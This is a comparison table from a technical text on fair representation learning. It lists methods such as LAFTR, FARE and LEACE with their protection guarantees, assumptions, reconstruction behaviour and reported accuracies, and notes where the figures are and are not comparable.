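### The methods side by side

No experiment has run all these methods on the same data at the same gap, so the accuracies below are comparable only within a dataset. LAFTR's figure comes from Song and colleagues. The Heritage Health figures average five conditions from the transfer test, and the gaps are measured, not certified. Every method assumes the population stays the same, and none covers the case where a user combines Z with other information about people.

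| Method | Who it protects against | What the owner must assume | Does reconstruction survive? | Accuracy at a similar gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | Any user, but only if the adversary is the best possible | Training found the best adversary | Yes, if β is positive | Adult, gap 0.03: 82.1% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | Any user | The estimated densities are accurate | Exactly, for someone who knows A | Health, gap ≤ 0.20: 73.5% |
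| FARE | Any user, with 95% confidence | The held-out sample is representative | Only coarsely, with one value per leaf | Health, gap ≤ 0.20: 72.8% |
| FRG | Users no better at separating the groups than the tested adversary, with the chosen confidence | For full protection, that adversary is the best possible | Yes, training rewards it | Usually better than FARE at small limits |
| LEACE | Linear models trained to predict A | The estimated averages are accurate | Mostly | Bios, gap 0.13: 79.4% |
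| KINDER | Users who rely only on differences that the prototypes measure | The prototypes are accurate and, for full protection, determine the whole distribution | Mostly, but less at higher orders | Bios, gap 0.14: 82.1% |
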